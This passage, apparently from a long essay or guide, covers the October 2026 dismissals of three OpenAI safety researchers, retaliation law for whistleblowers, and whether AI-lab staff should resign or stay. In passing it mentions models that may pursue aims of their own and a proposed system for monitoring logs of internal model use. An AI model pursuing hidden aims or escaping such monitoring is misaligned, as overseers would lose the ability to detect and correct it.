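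Wang heard a different reason, that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection unclear.

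OpenAI at first named nobody and said only that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times, *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded the same day, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers" (Common Dreams). He could only have been guessing, since OpenAI hadn't identified the information or the organization that allegedly received it.

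### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other safety bodies. They denied being the source for The Information's story and wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from his material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

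They made three recommendations in the letter, none about their own jobs. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with the rest of the field. They also wanted written rules for working with outside organizations.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that they agreed about monitoring and outside assessors but stood by the dismissals. In the reply, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), they said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and declined to argue the details in public. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ).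 It didn't directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies it meant (UA.News, *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*).

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions, due by 13 November. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to the House Democrats. From 3 January 2027, the new Democratic majorities in Congress will be able to subpoena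 an answer (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

### What nobody outside can settle

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle secrets? | Yes, more than once | They never shared confidential information outside the company | The messages and documents, with dates |
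| Did they have permission for their contacts? | It hadn't approved Signal | They stayed within their mandate | Any written permissions |
| Did OpenAI explain its reasons to them? | Their letter leaves out a significant breach | They got brief, spoken reasons | Notes of the dismissal meetings |
| Was their safety work a reason? | No | They believe it was | How OpenAI treated others who did the same things |

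Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI may be unable to prove what they contained, and the researchers can't use them to clear themselves. Korbak calls the setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and it is common enough that using it is little evidence of wrongdoing.

OpenAI had tolerated these critics for months. After Korbak complained that METR would get too little access, the company made him its contact with METR, which would be unusual if it wanted to silence him. However, it dismissed three of its best-known advocates of outside scrutiny at once and gave vague reasons. A possible innocent explanation is that people who work with outsiders have more opportunities to break rules about outsiders.

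What happened to the other people the security team interviewed could help show whose account is right. If some who had never criticized the company used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would look much stronger. OpenAI's account would look much stronger if equally outspoken colleagues went through the inquiry and faced no consequences.

It is also possible that OpenAI fired the three researchers without good grounds, but not as punishment for their views. Balesni wrote that part of him wished for this explanation, which he described as "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", in a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

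### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote a memo arguing that the company was not protecting its models and methods well enough against espionage. He sent it to the board after a major security incident. By his account, which thezvi retells in *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him an official warning for this.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information (Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner said the leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers six months earlier. According to the same post, he also said the company told him the security memo was the reason it dismissed him rather than giving him a warning. If the company did say this, it is nearly direct evidence of retaliation. OpenAI told the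 New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that the company could keep adult content from teenagers. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

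For the dismissals in 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI's stated reason concerned contact with outside researchers, so the alleged offence was closely connected with the employee's safety work. In Beiermeister's case, the alleged offence was separate from the safety work. This makes OpenAI's reason more plausible as an independent ground for dismissal, but even harder for outsiders to check, because the company also has to protect the colleague's privacy.

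### How an employee proves retaliation

An employee generally has to show four things: she made a report that the law protects, her employer knew or suspected that she had made it, the employer then harmed her, and the report helped cause the harm. The employer can argue that it would have done the same anyway.

In the October case, the employer's knowledge and the harm are easy to show, because Balesni had discussed his proposal with an executive and a board member, and losing a job is a harm. It is less clear whether the law protected what the three said. American statutes don't list METR or Redwood among the permitted recipients, and California's SB 53 requires a disclosure to describe a specific danger, which a proposal for an industry-wide rule may not do.

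Employers rarely admit that they dismissed someone for making a report, so courts look at the timing, whether the employer's explanation keeps changing, and how the employer treated others who broke the same rule. Courts differ considerably in how strong the proof must be.

Suppose the evaluator reports the shortened biology test to Compliance and also sends the test plan to a friend at METR from her private phone. The company finds out and dismisses her. Suppose a court thinks that her report played some part, but that there is a 60 per cent chance the company would have dismissed her for sending the plan alone. The results might be as follows if each law covered her report.

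| Law | What she must show | What the company must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Sarbanes-Oxley and the federal contractor laws | Her report contributed to the dismissal | "Clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway | She wins |
| National Labor Relations Act | Her protected activity was a motive | It would probably have dismissed her anyway | The company wins |
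| Laws that require "but-for" causation | It would probably have kept her if she had not reported | A lawful reason for the dismissal | The company wins |
| British law on dismissal | Some evidence that the report was the main reason (recent hires must prove it) | The main reason was something else | Uncertain |
| EU directive | She reported and suffered harm | It had justified grounds | Depends on the national court |

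Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing", but lawyers often think of it as about 75 per cent, so 60 per cent isn't enough. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the evaluator also doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to punish her, as the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). She could win even if her managers sincerely thought they were enforcing a rule, as long as her report also influenced their decision.

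In the British case *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher who thought his school's new computer system was insecure broke into it to prove his point, and then told the school. The Court of Appeal ruled against him, holding that the school had disciplined him for breaking in, not for his warning. An evaluator who copied confidential files to show how easily a thief could take them could lose for the same reason.

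### How often whistleblowers suffer

High estimates of retaliation often come from the study of corporate fraud by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. In 82 per cent of cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was publicly named, the employee said the company had dismissed them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. The figure is based on fewer than 40 cases.

Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples, totaling 18,781 people, in a 2005 meta-analysis. They calculated which conditions go with retaliation, but not how common it is. Retaliation tended to be worse for people who reported outside the organization and milder for those with supportive supervisors.

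Surveys of ordinary employees do not rely on famous cases, but their results depend heavily on how they define retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal civil servants, surveyed employees who had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or threats. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, 79 per cent of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had experienced retaliation, up from 44 per cent in 2017. Its broad definition can include being snubbed by colleagues.

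Known cases overstate how often employers punish staff for raising concerns, because cases that end in punishment are more likely to make the news. Suppose 1,000 employees raise serious concerns and their employers punish 200 of them. If researchers hear about one in five of the punished employees but only one in 100 of the others, they will know of 40 who were punished and 8 who weren't. They will report a punishment rate of 83 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

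The AI cases have the same bias. The three dismissed researchers say nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which makes the three less than 1 per cent of those who signed. An employee who only signs a mild letter therefore probably runs little risk of dismissal. The three had done much more than sign, and nobody has counted how many people did as much and kept their jobs.

### The staff who remain

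The three researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and Wang worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". This evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company, but current employees who were afraid would be unlikely to confirm it under their own names.

OpenAI's terms for its new outside assessors could add to the fear. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but a nervous employee wants to speak to them without her employer knowing, which these terms rule out. Apollo can't publish what staff say unless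 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something (thezvi).

Mills found more than two dozen sources for her Axios story in November, so some people are still talking. Fear may even have pushed some people towards journalists. If people can be dismissed for talking to an evaluator under their own names, talking to a reporter anonymously may seem safer. That would be bad for OpenAI, because it has far more control over what an evaluator publishes than over what a reporter publishes.

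### Making a justified dismissal believable

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, it would be hard to convince anyone, because publishing those reasons might expose secrets, invade the employees' privacy or lead to a lawsuit. Saying that it welcomes dissent doesn't help much, since it would say so even if its reasons were bad. As thezvi argues, the company needs signals that require a sacrifice or are credible for some other reason.

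The easiest step for an employer is to give each dismissed employee a letter stating what they did, when, and which rule it broke. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to him. The company could keep secrets out of the letter and let him decide whether to publish it. Outsiders would also learn something if he refused to publish it.

An independent review would be more convincing. The board could appoint a retired judge to read the evidence, interview both sides and publish a short conclusion. The judge should also compare the penalty with what the company did to other people who broke the same rule. Suppose an outsider thinks the dismissals are as likely to be justified as not, and that OpenAI would order such a review in 60 per cent of justified cases but only 10 per cent of unjustified ones. The announcement alone would then raise her estimate of the probability that the dismissals were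 justified from 50 to 86 per cent.

The most useful step the company could take for the staff who remain is to write the rules on outside contacts requested in the letter. It could also say that it won't punish anyone for good-faith contacts made before the rules took effect. This would require little change if the company is as forgiving of honest mistakes as its research leaders say.

### Records that protect an employee, and breaches that weaken her claim

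These help an employee show what happened and why:

- A dated report, sent on the company's systems, that names the danger or the rule and goes to someone who can act on it. An anonymous report protects her from punishment, but she may later struggle to prove that her employer knew it was hers.
- Written permission for any outside contacts.
- A private diary of when she raised the concern, who knew and how managers treated her afterwards, with no confidential details.
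- Her own performance reviews, in case the company later says her work was poor. In California she can also ask to see her personnel file.
- A written request for reasons, sent soon after a dismissal.
- Early legal advice, ideally before any security interview. California generally bars employers from demanding to see personal messages, but makes an exception for those they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct inquiry. Time limits can also be short, and a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley is normally due within 180 days.

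These give the company a reason of its own:

- Discussing work in disappearing messages or on unapproved apps. Deleting anything after an inquiry begins is much worse, because a court may assume it was damaging.
- Opening files or mailboxes she doesn't need, even if she still has access. She should report leftover access in writing and keep asking until someone removes it.
- Copying more documents than her report requires.
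- Lying to investigators, which can justify dismissal even if the original suspicion was wrong.
- Secretly recording a private meeting in California, where everyone present must consent.

A breach can hurt the evaluator even if the company finds it only after dismissing her. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper learned during a lawsuit that a secretary it had dismissed had copied confidential documents. The Supreme Court let her age-discrimination claim go ahead, but held that employees in such cases should not normally get their jobs back, and that back pay should generally stop on the day the employer discovered the misconduct. So the evaluator could prove that her company punished her for the report and still lose most of the unvested equity she was suing for.

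## Resigning, quietly or in public

Suppose the evaluator has tried everything short of leaving, and the company still launches the model after one week of testing. She can resign without permission, but she will then have no say in the next test. How much she loses depends on what she could still have achieved by staying.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked how declining organizations recover. Their customers or members can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Managers notice when people leave, but don't learn from it what went wrong. They can learn that from complaints, but few people complain unless they think somebody will listen.

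The chance to leave can strengthen a complaint, because managers listen more carefully to someone they might lose. It can also replace the complaint, because leaving is often less trouble. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to complain, had switched to lorries, and public money covered the lost fares. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, helps by keeping such people around long enough to complain.

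An AI developer could lose its most worried staff in the same way, and executives might mistake the resulting silence for agreement. In Granovetter's example of 100 colleagues and a letter, if the one person willing to sign first leaves, the other 99 hold the same opinions as before, but none of them signs.

Hirschman also saw that people can't fully leave an organization whose product affects everyone. An evaluator who resigns still has to live with her company's models, so she may prefer to stay and prevent something worse. He thought this reasoning had kept American officials in their posts during the Vietnam War, because the worse the policy became, the more they believed the government needed them.

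Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz (2019) tested whether exit strengthens voice, using Swedish emigration to the United States in the nineteenth century. Discontent could have caused both emigration and protest, so they used severe frosts in the 1860s, which started a first wave of emigration, especially from places close to a port. Later emigrants followed the first, so the frosts and a nearby port affected emigration for decades. Places that lost more people for these reasons had more labour movement members and strikers, and their local governments spent more on welfare.

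This is good evidence that departures can strengthen those who stay, probably because employers and officials then worry about losing them too. It doesn't show what happens when the people who leave are the main critics. Steven Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim (2003) came closer to addressing that question in a study of East Germany in 1989. Counties with some emigration had more protest, but beyond a certain level, further emigration was associated with less protest. A few resignations might therefore embolden an evaluator's colleagues, while a large exodus could leave nobody to complain. Unlike a county, a company can also choose who replaces the people who leave.

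### The case for staying

The usual reason to stay is that a replacement might care less. Suppose the evaluator has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting a dangerous decision reversed, and a less worried successor would have a 4 per cent chance. If the company takes three months to fill the post, the successor's chance in the first year is 3 per cent, so her departure lowers the chance of a reversal that year by 7 percentage points. If the successor is just as worried and persuasive, her departure lowers it by only 2.5 points.

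She can estimate this from how hard it is for her team to hire and what recent recruits have said in meetings. The loss will usually be greater at a company with very few safety staff than at one where many colleagues would raise the same objection. But her own 10 per cent may be too high. If her memo, report and offer of a trade all failed, she should lower it, though a single launch is weak evidence.

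How easily an employee could be replaced also affects how responsible they are for what the company does. An engineer may reason that his work does no harm because somebody else would do it, and also that he must stay because nobody else would object as he does. Both can be true, since technical skill is often easier to replace than a willingness to challenge one's manager, but the second is a reason to stay only if he has actually objected to something.

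A second argument for staying is that a few people can get even a careless company to adopt safeguards that need few resources. Safety researchers have discussed a scenario in which ten employees worry about models pursuing aims of their own, while the company mostly just claims to take the danger seriously. If staff there can start projects without much permission, the ten might build a system that checks the logs of internal model use for signs of trouble. They would have to make it easier for the company to let them continue than to dismiss them.

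Sceptics reply that almost anything useful changes somebody else's work. Checking logs afterwards may be an exception, but somebody still has to connect the system, keep it running and investigate what it finds. The ten would also need computing power. In a company with 1,000 researchers, their share by headcount would be 1 per cent. One optimistic estimate is 3 per cent. A sceptic suggested about 0.3 per cent, though he thought even that was enough for some useful research. Ten safety researchers chosen at random also may not have the political skill to get anything adopted.

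OpenAI publicly promised a team a share of its computing power, but executives refused requests from that team, which supports the sceptics on this point. So the argument for staying is stronger for someone who can name the safeguard she would build and the colleague who would let her install it.

### The case for leaving

One reason to leave is to avoid complicity. Even if the evaluator does her job well, the company can defend the launch by citing her one-week test that found no problems. She could stay and avoid some of that complicity by insisting that the report state how long the test ran. A pretraining researcher has no similar remedy, since his work makes the models more capable however he describes it.

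Another reason to resign is lost trust. If her managers lied to her about the test, she can't rely on the assurances that would make staying worthwhile. If they told her the truth but overruled her, she may still trust them to keep a bargain. She might also trust another team at the same company enough to move there.

The third reason, freedom to speak, is weaker than it looks, because her NDA will still cover the biology test after she leaves and some current employees already say a great deal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). An employee who only wants to publish a general opinion may therefore not need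 to resign, although OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 could reasonably make her nervous about publishing one.

Resigning can make an employee more believable. Jacob Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up money counts against the theory that he was advertising his employer's products, though it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

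### Breaking and binding

Research on defections from governments offers another way to describe the choice. In a 2025 guide for pro-democracy campaigners, Adam Fefer distinguishes "breaking", or leaving a group publicly, from "binding", or trying to change it from inside. Binding can include quiet persuasion, refusing a task, or staying in a post to keep a more compliant person out of it. Coxon broke with Anthropic by leaving and speaking publicly, while an evaluator who stayed but refused to sign a report calling the one-week test complete would be binding.

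Jonathan Pinckney and Claire Trilling (2024) studied efforts to win over groups a government depends on, such as courts and security forces, in countries where democracy was weakening. When campaigners relied mainly on quiet outreach, the group moved towards democracy about 39 per cent of the time. When they relied on protest, they did worse than if there had been no campaign. When members of these groups acted themselves, refusing to cooperate succeeded 67 per cent of the time and verbal protest 33 per cent.

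These figures seem to favour staying and refusing, but the samples are small and people may refuse mainly when they expect to win. A government also can't easily replace its judges, while a manager can give the evaluator's report to someone else the same afternoon. Her refusal would matter much only if the launch required her signature. And the company could sideline her and wait for her to make a mistake.

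The research concerned elected governments, and many of the defectors were risking their careers and friendships. This weakens another common objection, that people who defy governments risk violence while AI staff don't.

### Leike and the resignations of February 2026

| | What they said | What they gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products had come before safety, and his team lacked computing power | The joint leadership of the Superalignment team | OpenAI disbanded the team and set up a board safety committee; he joined Anthropic |
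| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | The world was in peril, from AI and much else | The leadership of a safeguards research team | Wide press coverage, but no known change of policy |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT could lead the company to manipulate users | Her research post | The same |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly | His post and all his Anthropic equity | Public support from colleagues, and calls for new laws |

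Leike's complaint was specific, and he had the standing to make it. But Sutskever left OpenAI and Vox revealed the company's exit terms in the same week, so we can't credit the new committee to Leike alone. Leike kept working on the problem by moving to a rival that he thought took safety more seriously, but OpenAI lost a critic who had known exactly how much computing power his team received.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) grouped together the safety researchers who publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February, but their resignations had little in common. Sharma planned to turn to poetry, and his warning named no decision that Anthropic could reverse. Hitzig used a newspaper essay to object to advertising, which OpenAI had just begun testing. Advertising earns money, so her case suggests that a clear demand isn't enough if granting it would be expensive.

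### Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a British mathematician who was 27 when he resigned. He had studied at Cambridge and briefly traded commodities, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He worked on pretraining at OpenAI for most of three years, then moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Four months later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry.

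He wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but admitted their fear in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which has the fullest version of his posts, in Turkish, adds a comparison of his two employers. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He was hopeful about an agreement among American companies but less so about avoiding a global race, and he thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. He ended by asking researchers whether they would keep quiet or use the moment to demand different conditions.

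He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (in Greek). He also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a rival, though he expected that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. He rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no secrets. Not revealing secrets made his claims easy to publish, but outsiders couldn't check what colleagues had told him in private.

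Coxon says he made the decision alone and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Some of them quickly promoted his posts, and critics accused him of joining a plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Seeking advice doesn't show there was a plot, but anyone who resigns publicly should expect reporters to ask who helped.

His remaining OpenAI shares caused him more trouble. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" and explained that he liked money, then a few days later promised to donate their full value to AI safety organizations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He would have done better to settle this before he resigned. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he joined a protest outside its offices and said that only political action would slow the companies down.

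### What followed his exit and what he caused

The clearest effect was on colleagues. Hubinger was plainly replying to Coxon, since he began his post by saying that Coxon was correct. According to Common Dreams, Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that developers carried on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they feared less responsible rivals. This resembles the East German pattern at low levels of emigration, where some people left and others spoke up.

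He probably got more people in Congress to pay attention. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) says the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by AI staff. One Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, asked for a special session on AI, according to CNA's article of the same title.

Most of the legislation predates Coxon's resignation. Six House members proposed independent security audits in July, and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said that month that he had been working on a bill "for quite a while". Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence a week before Coxon left. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after he resigned, but legislators must already have passed it.

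Coxon's influence on Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published four days after the resignation, is harder to assess. The essay doesn't name Coxon, and Amodei gave other reasons for writing it, the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Pachocki had also called for a coordinated slowdown two days before Coxon's post, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Coxon may have hurried Amodei or affected how many people read the essay, but he probably didn't give Amodei the idea.

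Amodei later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and said Coxon had been criticizing the industry and not Anthropic, according to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*. This is only partly right, because Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly. They also disagree about what should happen next. Amodei's plan commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but leaves any real slowdown to agreements with other companies and governments.

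Sharma had also left Anthropic with a grave warning seven months earlier, but far less happened afterward. Coxon's message was sharper, but he was also speaking after the attack on Hugging Face and during a week of other alarming news about AI. An employee who resigns the same way in a quieter month is unlikely to get 115 million views. Coxon acknowledged that his resignation wouldn't slow the race by itself, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

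### The choices in order

1. Set conditions for leaving in advance. The employee should write down what would make her leave, and by when, while she is still calm and before her shares rise again. The conditions should be events she can observe, so "if the company stops caring about safety" won't do. She can give a copy without confidential details to a friend who will ask her about it later. This protects her from the reasoning that kept Hirschman's officials in their jobs, and also from resigning after one bad meeting.
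2. Decide whether to tell leadership. If she announces her conditions beforehand, she is making a threat, which may work but may also get her excluded from the next decision. If she keeps them private, they put no pressure on anybody, so she should at least explain her reasons when she goes. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice concerned. This is a flattering story for Anthropic to tell, and thezvi points out that candidates may say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. But Hirschman would agree that managers learn little from an unexplained departure.
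3. Time the exit. She should first file any report that the law protects, while she is still clearly an employee, and hand over her unfinished safety work to someone careful. If she leaves just before a launch, she may be abandoning the last chance to improve it. Waiting for more shares to vest is reasonable for a fixed period, but there will be another $83,000 or so every month.
4. Sign or refuse the exit papers. A lawyer should read them first, since a non-disparagement clause could take away the freedom she is resigning to gain.
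5. Speak or stay silent. By one account, most people who leave over safety don't directly criticize the company afterwards, and many go mainly because the work has become unpleasant or they expect to do better research elsewhere. Silence keeps former colleagues willing to talk to her and makes a later return easier. If she speaks, she should separate what she saw from what she fears, as Coxon did, and disclose any shares she still holds.

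### The evaluator's decision

Suppose that on 1 June, before her manager replied to the memo, the evaluator wrote down two conditions for resigning. She would leave by 31 August if the company both launched without the stricter biology safeguards and refused to set a minimum length for the next test. Both had to be met because one rushed test might be a mistake, but a refusal to prevent another would show that leadership meant to carry on in the same way.

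The company launches in late June with ordinary safeguards. In July she asks for a two-week minimum on the next model. If her manager agrees and writes it into the test protocol, she should probably stay, since a successor might not defend the new minimum. She should also stay if he finally shows her a sound test by an outside laboratory, because that would mean her objection to the launch was wrong.

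If he refuses and gives no reason, both conditions hold. She has $2.5 million of unvested equity to lose and little evidence that another year would go better. Before resigning, she checks that her report to the attorney general includes the launch date and the safeguards the company used, because her departure won't restore the missing three weeks. Then she tells her manager and the head of research why she is leaving, and refuses to sign any clause that forbids criticism.

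If she decides to speak publicly, she might write, "I resigned because I think my company accepts too much risk in order to launch quickly. I can't discuss particular tests." She shouldn't call the model dangerous, because nobody tested it for long enough to know whether it is.
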